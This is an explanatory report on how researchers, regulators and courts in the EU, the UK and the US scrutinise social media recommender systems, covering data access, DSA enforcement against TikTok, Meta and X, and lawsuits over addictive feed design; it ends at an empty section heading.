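Under European data protection law, people can ask a platform for a copy of their own records and pass it on to researchers. In 2024, Savvas Zannettou and colleagues reported on 9.2 million recommended videos from the TikTok histories of 347 people who had done this. People's daily use tended to grow the longer they had been on the app. Unlike test accounts and most browser extensions, these histories capture real use on phones. But volunteers may be unusual, and people who quit TikTok because they disliked it are probably less likely to donate their data. The records also leave out the videos that TikTok considered and rejected, so they can't show that a different ranking would have kept people on the app for less time.

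A browser extension can record a feed as it loads, though it usually misses phone use. It can also change the feed, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did for thousands of people. In late 2023, Stephanie Wang and colleagues had 243 X users spend one week on the ranked feed and one week on the time-ordered feed, in random order. The ranked feed contained less news, but the news was slightly more reliable and less likely to match the user's politics.

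This seems to conflict with the results from the test accounts on X, which were shown more from their own side. But Ye and colleagues looked only at posts from accounts that the test accounts didn't follow, while Wang's team looked at news in the whole feed. The researchers also had the test accounts follow only media and politicians, to keep other interests from affecting the results. A real person who also follows a football club and some relatives gives the software much more data to use.

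### What source code leaves out

The typical mistake in reading released code is to treat a number in it as an effect. For example, the formula in X's code of August 2026 gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, but these weights don't measure the effects of likes and replies.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 0.2% | 0.06 |
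| Political argument in January | 4% | 1% | 0.07 |
| Political argument in March | 4% | 0.6% | 0.05 |

A recommender's rankings can change even when nobody changes its code. For example, it might rank an argument above a photo in January and below it in March, because people have become tired of arguing and the model has learned this from their behaviour.

An outsider who has only the code can't tell which post comes first in either month. The chances come from the model's parameters, which are numbers it has learned from past behaviour. Twitter's 2023 ranker had about 48 million of them. With the parameters, an outsider could score a given post for a given user, but would still need to know which other posts were competing for the same place. Even then, the outsider would not know how people would have behaved if a reply had counted for 3. Only an experiment can show that, and the company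 has usually run one.

Suppose an auditor wants to know what happened when a company cut the reply weight from 5 to 3. The auditor would first need a change log with the date of the change and the versions of the code, weights and model running before and after it. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake the effects of another change made that week for effects of the cut. The proposal staff wrote at the time would show what they hoped to achieve and which alternatives they rejected.

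The auditor would then need the full results of the A/B test, including measures that got worse. With logs of the posts that the software considered for a sample of users, and the predictions for each post, the auditor could recalculate the order under both weights and see which posts moved. Neither the results nor the logs would reveal slow effects, so the company would also have to keep a small random group of users on the old weight for several months. Because people who write posts adapt to a new weight too, the auditor would also need to track what they published before and after the change.

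### Requesting platforms' data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, could in principle give researchers many of these records. It covers platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU and allows research only on systemic risks there, such as threats to elections or to minors. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, researchers apply to the platform for public data, such as posts, and to a national regulator for internal data. That regulator decides whether to request the internal data on their behalf.

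The procedure for public data has existed since 2023. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how X handled it, based on the European Commission's decision to fine the company. For the first five months, X had no defined process and approved nobody. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications, and it named only three employees who assessed them, all part-time. The Commission also concluded that X can't use its terms of service to stop qualified researchers from scraping public posts (collecting them automatically from the site). In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for improving access (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had preliminarily found in October 2025 that TikTok and Meta were also failing to give researchers adequate access.

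Access to public data solves only part of the problem. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that the data researchers get differs from what ordinary users can see, because platforms decide which formats, accounts and older records to include. Even a complete collection of public posts would show only what people published. In the amplification example, researchers could get the 10% from it, but not the 15% or the 18%.

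The procedure for internal data opened at the end of October 2025. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report that their team applied the same day. They wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and asked for records of reshares outside the app, reported posts and internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator, which handles TikTok because its European base is in Ireland, rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven criteria. The regulator found that the team hadn't proved they were researchers, although they worked full-time at two Dutch universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority deciding the case.

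Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they treated the application like a grant proposal. It is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. Requiring this is reasonable for sensitive data, but it favours large, rich universities. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win funding and need funding to get through the application.

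Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had obtained any internal data. In mid-September, regulators still hadn't approved any applications, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). So for at least the procedure's first ten months, nobody learned anything from it about how a recommender works.

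Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues conclude in *From Policy to Practice* that researchers can request individual users' recommendation histories and internal documentation. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets the detailed rules, gives the results of A/B tests as another example of data they can request. But researchers have to name the data they want, and Bruns notes that platforms' catalogues of what they hold were still superficial in September. A researcher who doesn't know that a company kept a group of users on an old ranking is unlikely to ask for that group's records.

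### Audits that platforms pay for

Article 37 of the DSA requires each very large platform to hire an independent firm every year to check whether it is meeting its duties. The platform must let the auditors see all relevant data, which is access that researchers are still waiting for. For each duty, the auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

Audits under the Digital Services Act don't necessarily show how a recommender affects users. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines four reports from the first round of audits in 2024, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. One duty it considers is offering a feed that doesn't use profiling. An auditor can confirm that this option exists and works without learning anything about how the default feed affects people who never change it. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know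 About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the latest assessments and audits don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses sampling, which can also limit what an auditor finds. Suppose a recommender floods the feed of one user in a thousand with posts about self-harm. An auditor who checks 60 feeds at random has a 6% chance of finding at least one of these users, and would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. An auditor who knew which users were most at risk could check their feeds first, but somebody at the company would have to identify them.

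Auditors don't always go easy on the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for two years in a row, and rejected the site's argument that age checks would push people towards less safe sites. But anyone can see whether a site checks its visitors' ages. To reach a similar verdict on a ranking weight, an auditor would have to ask for the A/B tests and judge whether the company should have acted on them.

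## What does European law require of platforms that rank content?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain how they rank content, but it doesn't set ranking weights or specify what a feed should maximise. The largest platforms, those that about 10% of the EU's population use every month, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, must also look for the harm their systems could do, reduce it, and offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. The European Commission supervises these platforms, and in August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to its list.

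| Article | What the platform must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of its ranking and why some matter more than others | Which parameters are "main", and every weight |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks, including those from the recommender's design | How likely and how severe it considers each risk |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Which measures to take |
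| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | What that version shows, and whether it is the default |

### Explaining the ranking

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act applies to nearly all online platforms, with an exemption for small companies. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, how they rank content. If a platform offers several ways of ordering the feed, users must be able to switch between them where the feed appears.

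The platform doesn't have to publish any numbers, so its explanation can be accurate and still reveal little about what users will see. Suppose a platform states that replies count for more than likes because they show that a post started a conversation. That statement is true whether a reply counts as two likes or thirteen, but in the earlier example of two posts, the one more likely to be liked ranks higher if a reply counts as two likes, and the other ranks higher if it counts as thirteen.

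Creators have a separate right when a platform penalises them. According to AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, a platform must explain a decision to demote content and let the user challenge it. This should make it harder for platforms to demote posts without telling their authors. But the right applies only to posts demoted for breaking the law or the platform's own rules. It does not cover a post that ranked low because the model predicted few replies.

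### Assessing and reducing risks

Under Article 34, a very large platform must assess its risks at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks it must consider include effects on elections, fundamental rights, minors and people's mental wellbeing. Because the law covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, the Commission has to show that the company should have seen a risk and didn't properly examine or reduce it. It doesn't have to prove that a feed made a particular teenager ill, which the existing experiments could not establish.

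Article 35 then requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. It lists some, including testing and adapting the recommender, but a company can choose others. In deciding what is reasonable and proportionate, a company can consider costs and the effect on free expression. Effectiveness is a more demanding requirement, because a company can't show that a measure works just by describing it.

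There are good reasons to leave this much to the platforms. A rule written for short videos would make little sense for a shop or an encyclopaedia, and a platform's staff know its ranking better than any official does. But the company that rates the risk also earns money from the feature that creates it, and has less to fix if it rates the risk low. Independent auditors review the work each year, though they too have to judge it against a fairly vague standard.

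### A feed without profiling

Article 38 lets people on very large platforms opt out of personalised ranking. Meta offers time-ordered feeds, while TikTok's alternative shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so it still depends on other people's engagement. Neither is necessarily better than a personalised feed. In the 2020 Meta study, time order reduced incivility on Facebook but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources. The value of the option also depends on how easy it is to select and keep.

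In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached the DSA, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling but returned them to the profiled feed when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. Someone who opened Instagram eight times a day would have had to repeat the choice almost 3,000 times a year. The court ordered Meta to make the feed without profiling easy to reach in the Netherlands and to remember users' choices, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

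The court made this order in summary proceedings, which produce a quick provisional ruling. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that such questions belong to the Commission and other regulators, not to national courts. Peers writes that EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court themselves. If they can, a campaign group with a clear complaint could get an order much faster than the Commission could issue a decision. Such lawsuits would probably work best for duties as definite as this one, because a judge can easily check whether an app remembers a setting but would have much more trouble deciding whether a company had rated a risk correctly.

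### TikTok's addictive design

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. Such proceedings can lead to preliminary findings, which set out the Commission's provisional view. The company can examine the evidence and reply. The Commission may then adopt a final decision, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or accept binding commitments.

In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. It preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use when assessing its risks, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok already collects this information, so these signs are not difficult to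 measure.

The Commission also thought TikTok's screen-time tools did little because users could easily dismiss them. In TikTok's own tests, which became public through Kentucky's lawsuit, its one-hour prompt for teenagers reduced average use by only about a minute and a half a day. The Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks, disable infinite scroll over time and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

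Further findings in July concerned children's accounts. The European Commission wants TikTok to give these accounts stricter privacy settings and to stop recommending minors' videos to other users through its main feed, For You. Most of the debate is about children as viewers, but the change to recommendations would protect those who post videos.

### Harmless videos in harmful quantities

The European Commission's findings of 6 November 2026 deal with ranking more directly. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and thinks TikTok did not adequately assess or reduce the risk.

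*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said they had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. Such a video may be harmless by itself, so content moderation can't solve the problem. The officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform.

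Commission officials analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design, and obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. They said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm, which is plausible because an observer can establish that a feed repeats itself by watching what it recommends. The officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok can challenge the evidence in the case file, but for now other researchers can't judge how closely the Commission's accounts resembled those of real users.

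TikTok says the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The Commission disputes that this control works. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that the "not interested" button may not be enough, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something. Officials also told Martin that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

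### TikTok's assessment of itself

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, in which the company calls rabbit holes "Concentrated Content". TikTok accepts in the report that recommendations based on past behaviour can narrow what people see, and that watching similar videos repeatedly may affect their wellbeing even when every video follows the rules.

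The report then puts this risk into a wider category, "Online Engagement Risks", along with dangerous challenges, long periods of use and the effects of comparing oneself with others. TikTok gives the whole category a single set of ratings. It considers harm likely and its severity medium-high, and puts the overall risk at medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Nobody can tell from these ratings how serious TikTok thinks repetition is, or whether it is worse for a 14-year-old than for an adult. (The report also counts users as minors by the age they declare, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 is assessed as an adult.)

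Isola also found little information on how TikTok had studied the recommendations that follow a first video. A useful assessment would show how often they were on the same theme as that video, whether they became more extreme and whether people stayed longer as a result.

TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is designed to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that are allowed but could become a problem in quantity. The report doesn't state how much repetition the models allow, and the safeguard's effect depends heavily on that limit. Suppose a user who lingers on sad videos watches 100 videos in an evening, and TikTok could choose among these rules.

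| Rule | Most sad videos the user could see |
|---|---|
| No dispersion | 100 |
| Never two in a row | 50 |
| At most one in any three | 34 |
| At most one in any ten | 10 |

A company could call any of the last three rules dispersion. Under the first of them, half the user's evening could still be sad videos. The rules also depend on the software recognising that two videos share a theme. If it labels one "heartbreak" and the next "loneliness", even the strictest rule might allow both.

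To support its rating of the remaining risk, TikTok cites how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that these figures can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. In the example, if moderators removed two prohibited videos before the user saw them, TikTok would report two removals whether the user saw ten sad videos or fifty. A rise in removals might mean that moderators had improved, or just that people had uploaded more prohibited videos. Isola adds that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether the controls changed anyone's feed.

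A proper test would compare similar users with and without dispersion, measuring the longest run of videos on one theme or the share of an evening's viewing that the theme took up. TikTok seems to have had a similar comparison. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. We can't know from his death what the changes would have done for him, but it shows the danger of withholding a safeguard from people in order to measure its effect. A company that has collected such evidence has little excuse for giving regulators removal figures instead.

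### Ranking without viewing time

The Commission has asked TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose what to recommend. It also wants the company to rely more on preferences that users state, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly.

People send a signal through their viewing time without meaning to. Somebody may watch an upsetting video to the end because it is upsetting, and the ranking system counts this as a reason to show another. Under the two-selves model, disabling this signal would give the reflective self more influence, but it would also remove most of what TikTok knows about its users. People engage with little more than 5% of the posts TikTok recommends, so someone who watches 200 videos produces 200 viewing times and perhaps ten likes, comments or shares. Recommendations would almost certainly get worse at first, especially for new users and people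 who never like, comment or share.

The remaining signals would have some of the same fault. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) notes that people also like or share videos to draw attention to a subject, rather than to see more of it themselves. A person with an eating disorder might explicitly ask for videos about losing weight. A platform that ranked purely by stated preferences would still need to limit repetition for some subjects and test whether the limit worked.

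The Commission has not yet ordered any of this. It might drop the demand after reading TikTok's reply, or accept a weaker change as a commitment. The November findings were its fifth preliminary findings against TikTok and came 33 months after the case began, but it had not yet fined the company. In December 2025 it closed the part of the case on advert transparency by accepting commitments. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that the DSA allows interim measures where users risk serious damage, so the Commission could act sooner. The Zentrum estimates the largest possible fine at roughly €10 billion.

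Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, blames this slowness on the law's design. The Commission has to wait for a platform's own assessment and then show that the assessment falls short, without having set a clear standard beforehand. Dittmer, whose organisation Amnesty International has published two large studies of TikTok's feed, wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet. A standard such as "no more than one in ten" would be far quicker to enforce. But it would be easier to satisfy on paper, and regulators would have to choose the number with the same thin evidence everyone else has.

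### What the Commission has decided about Meta and X

In July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings on addictive design against Facebook and Instagram as well. Digital Journal's *EU tells Meta to change Facebook, Instagram's 'addictive design'* (2026) reports that the Commission accused Meta of failing to limit the risks from features meant to keep people on the apps, especially the risks to children and vulnerable adults. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Instagram has been running since May 2024 and had produced no findings by early November. Officials told Martin that they were looking beyond TikTok, so the November case may indicate what they will ask of Meta.

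Meta's two most recent cases concern other matters. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to the findings, Meta had identified this risk in four successive annual reports, but the risk had remained largely unchanged, which suggests that a company can complete the risk assessment every year without learning much from it. The Commission also accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, as Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reported the same day.

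| Company | Subject | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Paid checkmarks, advert archive, researchers' access | December 2025 | Final decision and €120 million fine, which X is challenging |
| TikTok | Addictive design | February 2026 | Preliminary |
| TikTok | Children's accounts | July 2026 | Preliminary |
| Meta | Addictive design | July 2026 | Preliminary |
| TikTok | Repeated harmful recommendations | November 2026 | Preliminary |
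| Meta | Scam adverts | December 2026 | Preliminary |
| Meta | Reporting content and challenging moderation | December 2026 | Binding commitments |

According to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025), the Commission fined X on the grounds that its paid blue checkmark misled users, its archive of adverts was sparse and hard to use, and the company obstructed researchers. The checkmark exposed people to scams such as impersonation, according to the complaint described in Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2025). None of the grounds was ranking, although people sometimes cite the fine as proof that Europe punishes companies for their algorithms. Twitter's 2023 code had also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts, but this was not one of the reasons for the fine.

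X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In a statement reproduced by ADF International, a legal group that criticises the decision, X calls the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and says the Commission misread the company's obligations. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct the violations. Better access for researchers might eventually help outsiders study X's ranking, but correcting these violations doesn't require X to change the weights in its ranking system.

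The Commission is investigating X's recommender separately. In January 2026 it extended a 2023 case to examine whether X had assessed the risks of its ranking, including its move to a system based on Grok. This investigation is much closer to the TikTok case of November, and a decision in either case would be the first real test of how far Article 35 lets the Commission intervene in a ranking formula.

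### Two proposals for firmer rules

The Commission has proposed two laws that would add more specific rules alongside the DSA's general duties. Neither is in force, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can still rewrite both.

It introduced the KIDS Act in September 2026. According to Martin, the law would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, and officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The word "solely" could let a platform claim to comply by adding one survey answer to its formula with a tiny weight, which would hardly change the order of posts. To prevent this, the final text would need to specify how much the other signals must count, or require companies to show that children's feeds had changed.

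The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026, is a consumer law and would cover far more companies than the DSA's strictest duties do. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the Act's statement that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Consumer law mostly protects people's decisions about buying things, but with this wording it would also clearly cover a design that manipulates someone into scrolling for another hour without spending anything.

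Article 17 of the proposal names features that can encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks (rewards for using an app every day). It would mostly require companies to let people turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies have designed and tested to be hard to resist. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

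The objection is strong. Few people change their settings, and those who most need to turn off infinite scroll may be the least likely to do it late at night. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made consent choices hard to navigate and people then blamed the law. Article 29 of the proposal would partly address this by banning designs that undermine the new rules, but it would not help people who never look for the setting.

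An off-by-default rule, like an off switch, would leave autoplay available to the many people who like it, since anyone could turn it back on. That is a reply to supporters of the off switch who say a law shouldn't take a convenience away from everybody because some people overuse it. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who favoured EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to these features. The figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it doesn't establish what most Europeans want.

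Companies would have 12 months to comply once the law entered into force, and the Commission could fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some of the most widespread breaches, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The features that Article 17 names mostly concern how a feed delivers posts rather than how it picks them, so a platform could let users turn off infinite scroll and still rank posts by viewing time.

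### Children's feeds in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, is more specific than the DSA about what children's feeds may contain. Services that children are likely to use have had to follow its child safety duties since July 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes on how to comply. Under these codes, companies whose recommenders pose a medium or high risk should keep content that is likely to be pornographic, or to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, out of children's feeds. They should also make some other material, such as violent content and bullying, less prominent. A company that follows the codes counts as having complied. It may use other methods, but it has to justify them.

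These rules require a result that an inspector can check. Using a child's test account, the inspector can look for posts promoting self-harm, and finding many would be evidence of a breach, regardless of whether the company rated its risk as medium or high. However, rules about kinds of content work best when a single post is clearly harmful. A "What I eat in a day" video usually isn't, and a child could see hundreds of them without seeing one that promotes an eating disorder. Ofcom's guidance covers part of this gap by identifying content that stigmatises body types or promotes hopelessness as a risk to children. The British rules on children's feeds also depend on knowing who is a child, and they don't protect the vulnerable adults whom the Commission included in its case against TikTok.

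Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The fines it imposed in 2025 were much smaller, and none concerned ranking. Like the Commission, it began with breaches that were easy to prove, fining the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering a request for information and a group of pornography sites £1 million for inadequate age checks.

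## Can platforms be held liable in the United States for what they recommend?

In the United States, the main challenges to platforms' feeds have come from lawsuits. An injured person who sues has to prove that the feed harmed them, whereas European regulators can challenge a feed without proving that it harmed any particular person. Plaintiffs also have to overcome the protections that platforms have under the First Amendment and a 1996 statute known as Section 230.

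### The two shields

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory message on one of its boards, partly because it removed offensive posts and so behaved like a publisher. A service that removed nothing would have been less likely to be held liable. Congress responded the next year with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue the post's author but not Facebook. Courts have mostly read Section 230 to cover whatever publishers traditionally do with other people's material, such as deciding whether to publish or withdraw it.

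The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech, and a court's award of damages counts as government action. The amendment protects a newspaper's choice of what to print, including letters and adverts that other people wrote. But a newspaper can still be liable for libel.

Section 230 covers other people's information, while the First Amendment also covers the platform's own speech. This makes it hard for a platform to use both defenses for the same ranking. If the ranking is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it, but Section 230 may not. If the ranking only passes on what others have posted, Section 230 fits well, but the platform has a weaker First Amendment claim that the ranking is its own speech.

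Platforms usually invoke both Section 230, on the grounds that users created the content, and the First Amendment, on the grounds that choosing what to recommend is the platform's own expression. These defenses are less contradictory than they sound. A newspaper editor's choice of letters expresses something about the newspaper, though each letter is still its writer's work. The outcome depends largely on whether the plaintiff is complaining about the content itself or the platform's choice to recommend it.

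### Gonzalez, Moody and Anderson

In November 2015 Islamic State attackers in Paris killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student. Her family sued Google under an anti-terrorism law, arguing that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Supreme Court took the case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations. In May 2023 it held in a related case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that platforms had not aided a terrorist attack by running algorithms that treated Islamic State's posts like any others. The same day, it sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court without addressing Section 230, because the family's claim seemed to fail for the same reason.

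*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited large platforms' power to remove or demote posts. A majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own content standards, and that a state can't interfere just to get a better balance of views. The Court didn't strike down either law. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had looked mainly at feeds and had not considered everything else the laws might cover, such as direct messages. In a footnote, the Court said it was not addressing feeds that "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to content standards, which is much of what an engagement-based ranker does.

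Eight weeks later, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court applied the reasoning of *Moody* to Section 230. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, had died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok's For You feed had recommended a video of it to her. The Third Circuit reasoned that if curation is a platform's own expression, as in *Moody*, then this recommendation was TikTok's own speech and Section 230 did not apply. The court did not decide whether TikTok had been negligent or whether the First Amendment would protect the company. It also suggested that the result might have been different if the girl had searched for the video.

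*Anderson*'s argument from *Moody* is weaker than it looks, because the Supreme Court had explicitly declined to give a view on feeds driven by users' behaviour. The text of Section 230 also somewhat favours TikTok, because it defines the services it covers to include providers of tools that "pick, choose" and "organize" content. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) defends the position in its title. Still, the Third Circuit reasonably pointed out that nobody had asked TikTok for this video, and that the girl's mother was complaining about TikTok's decision to show it to a child.

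A growing number of courts have disagreed with *Anderson*, according to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025). One was a New York appeals court, which held in July 2025 that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protect platforms. It warned that the opposite result would mean "the end of the Internet as we know it". This seems exaggerated, since *Anderson* has bound federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware since August 2024 and social media is still available there.

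### Suing over the design

Many plaintiffs now try to avoid the question of whose speech a recommendation is by arguing that the platform is a badly designed product, like a car with faulty brakes. An important precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on photos and videos. Parents whose sons died in a crash at over 100 miles an hour argued that the filter had encouraged the speeding. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let them sue. Snap could have made the filter safer without altering anything its users posted, so the claim did not treat Snap as a publisher.

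The first trial of this theory against social media feeds was held in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the companies repeatedly objected to evidence that they said was about content, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube also argued that it is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

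The jury had to decide whether each company had been negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and whether its negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. Under California law, a substantial factor must be more than trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one, and the plaintiff has to show only that the negligence was more likely than not such a factor. Jurors could therefore believe that Kaley had other serious troubles and still find for her, so Meta's response that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" doesn't fully address the verdict.

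In March the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The verdict concerns one woman and does not fill the gaps in research on how feeds affect teenagers.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Judges rarely grant such requests, because a verdict stands if the evidence could support it, even if the judge disagrees. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. The appeal matters more than Kuhl's ruling, because appeal judges decide questions of law afresh and could hold that Section 230 should have kept the case from the jury.

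Meta took in $201 billion in 2025, or about $6 million every 16 minutes. But some 2,400 similar suits are pending in the federal courts alone, and if each ended in a $6 million award, the total would be $14.4 billion. Many would fail, but the possible total is too large for the companies to ignore.

They therefore asked the Ninth Circuit to stop the federal suits before trial, arguing that Section 230 covers even the claim that they failed to warn users about addictive design. On 10 August 2026 the court ruled that it had no power to hear the appeal yet, because appeals normally come after a trial (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). It did not decide what Section 230 covers. The ruling was still a substantial loss for the companies, because much of the value of a legal shield lies in avoiding a trial. Trials are expensive and can expose embarrassing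 documents, such as the old emails about time spent that jurors saw in Los Angeles. The first school district trials are not due until February 2027.

States have won much larger sums. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in a case brought by New Mexico's prosecutors found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. Stanciuc reports that on 7 August a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million for a youth mental health fund, bringing the total to $942 million.

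Eleven days later, the claims of four of the 29 states that had sued Meta in 2023 went to trial in Oakland, California. The amount at stake was $1.4 trillion, seven times Meta's annual revenue. After about a week, while Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, was on the witness stand, the two sides announced a settlement covering 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the amount as $17 billion, while *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) gives it as up to $16.8 billion, based on court records.

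Under the proposed terms, Meta would impose a hard cap on children's daily use, add pauses, stop push notifications during school hours, check ages more carefully and limit features such as "like" counts. It would also add controls against bullying and harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. These changes are significant, but most concern when and how long children use the apps, and none of the terms Ortutay lists would change what the feed maximises.

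Because of the settlement, the trial also produced no ruling on Section 230. The Supreme Court may get another chance to rule on it. In August, Meta asked the Court to review a Nevada court's decision to let the state's attorney general pursue similar claims, which Meta argues both shields bar (MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026)). If Nevada is among the 47 states, the settlement might make a ruling unnecessary.

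### The Buffalo shooting

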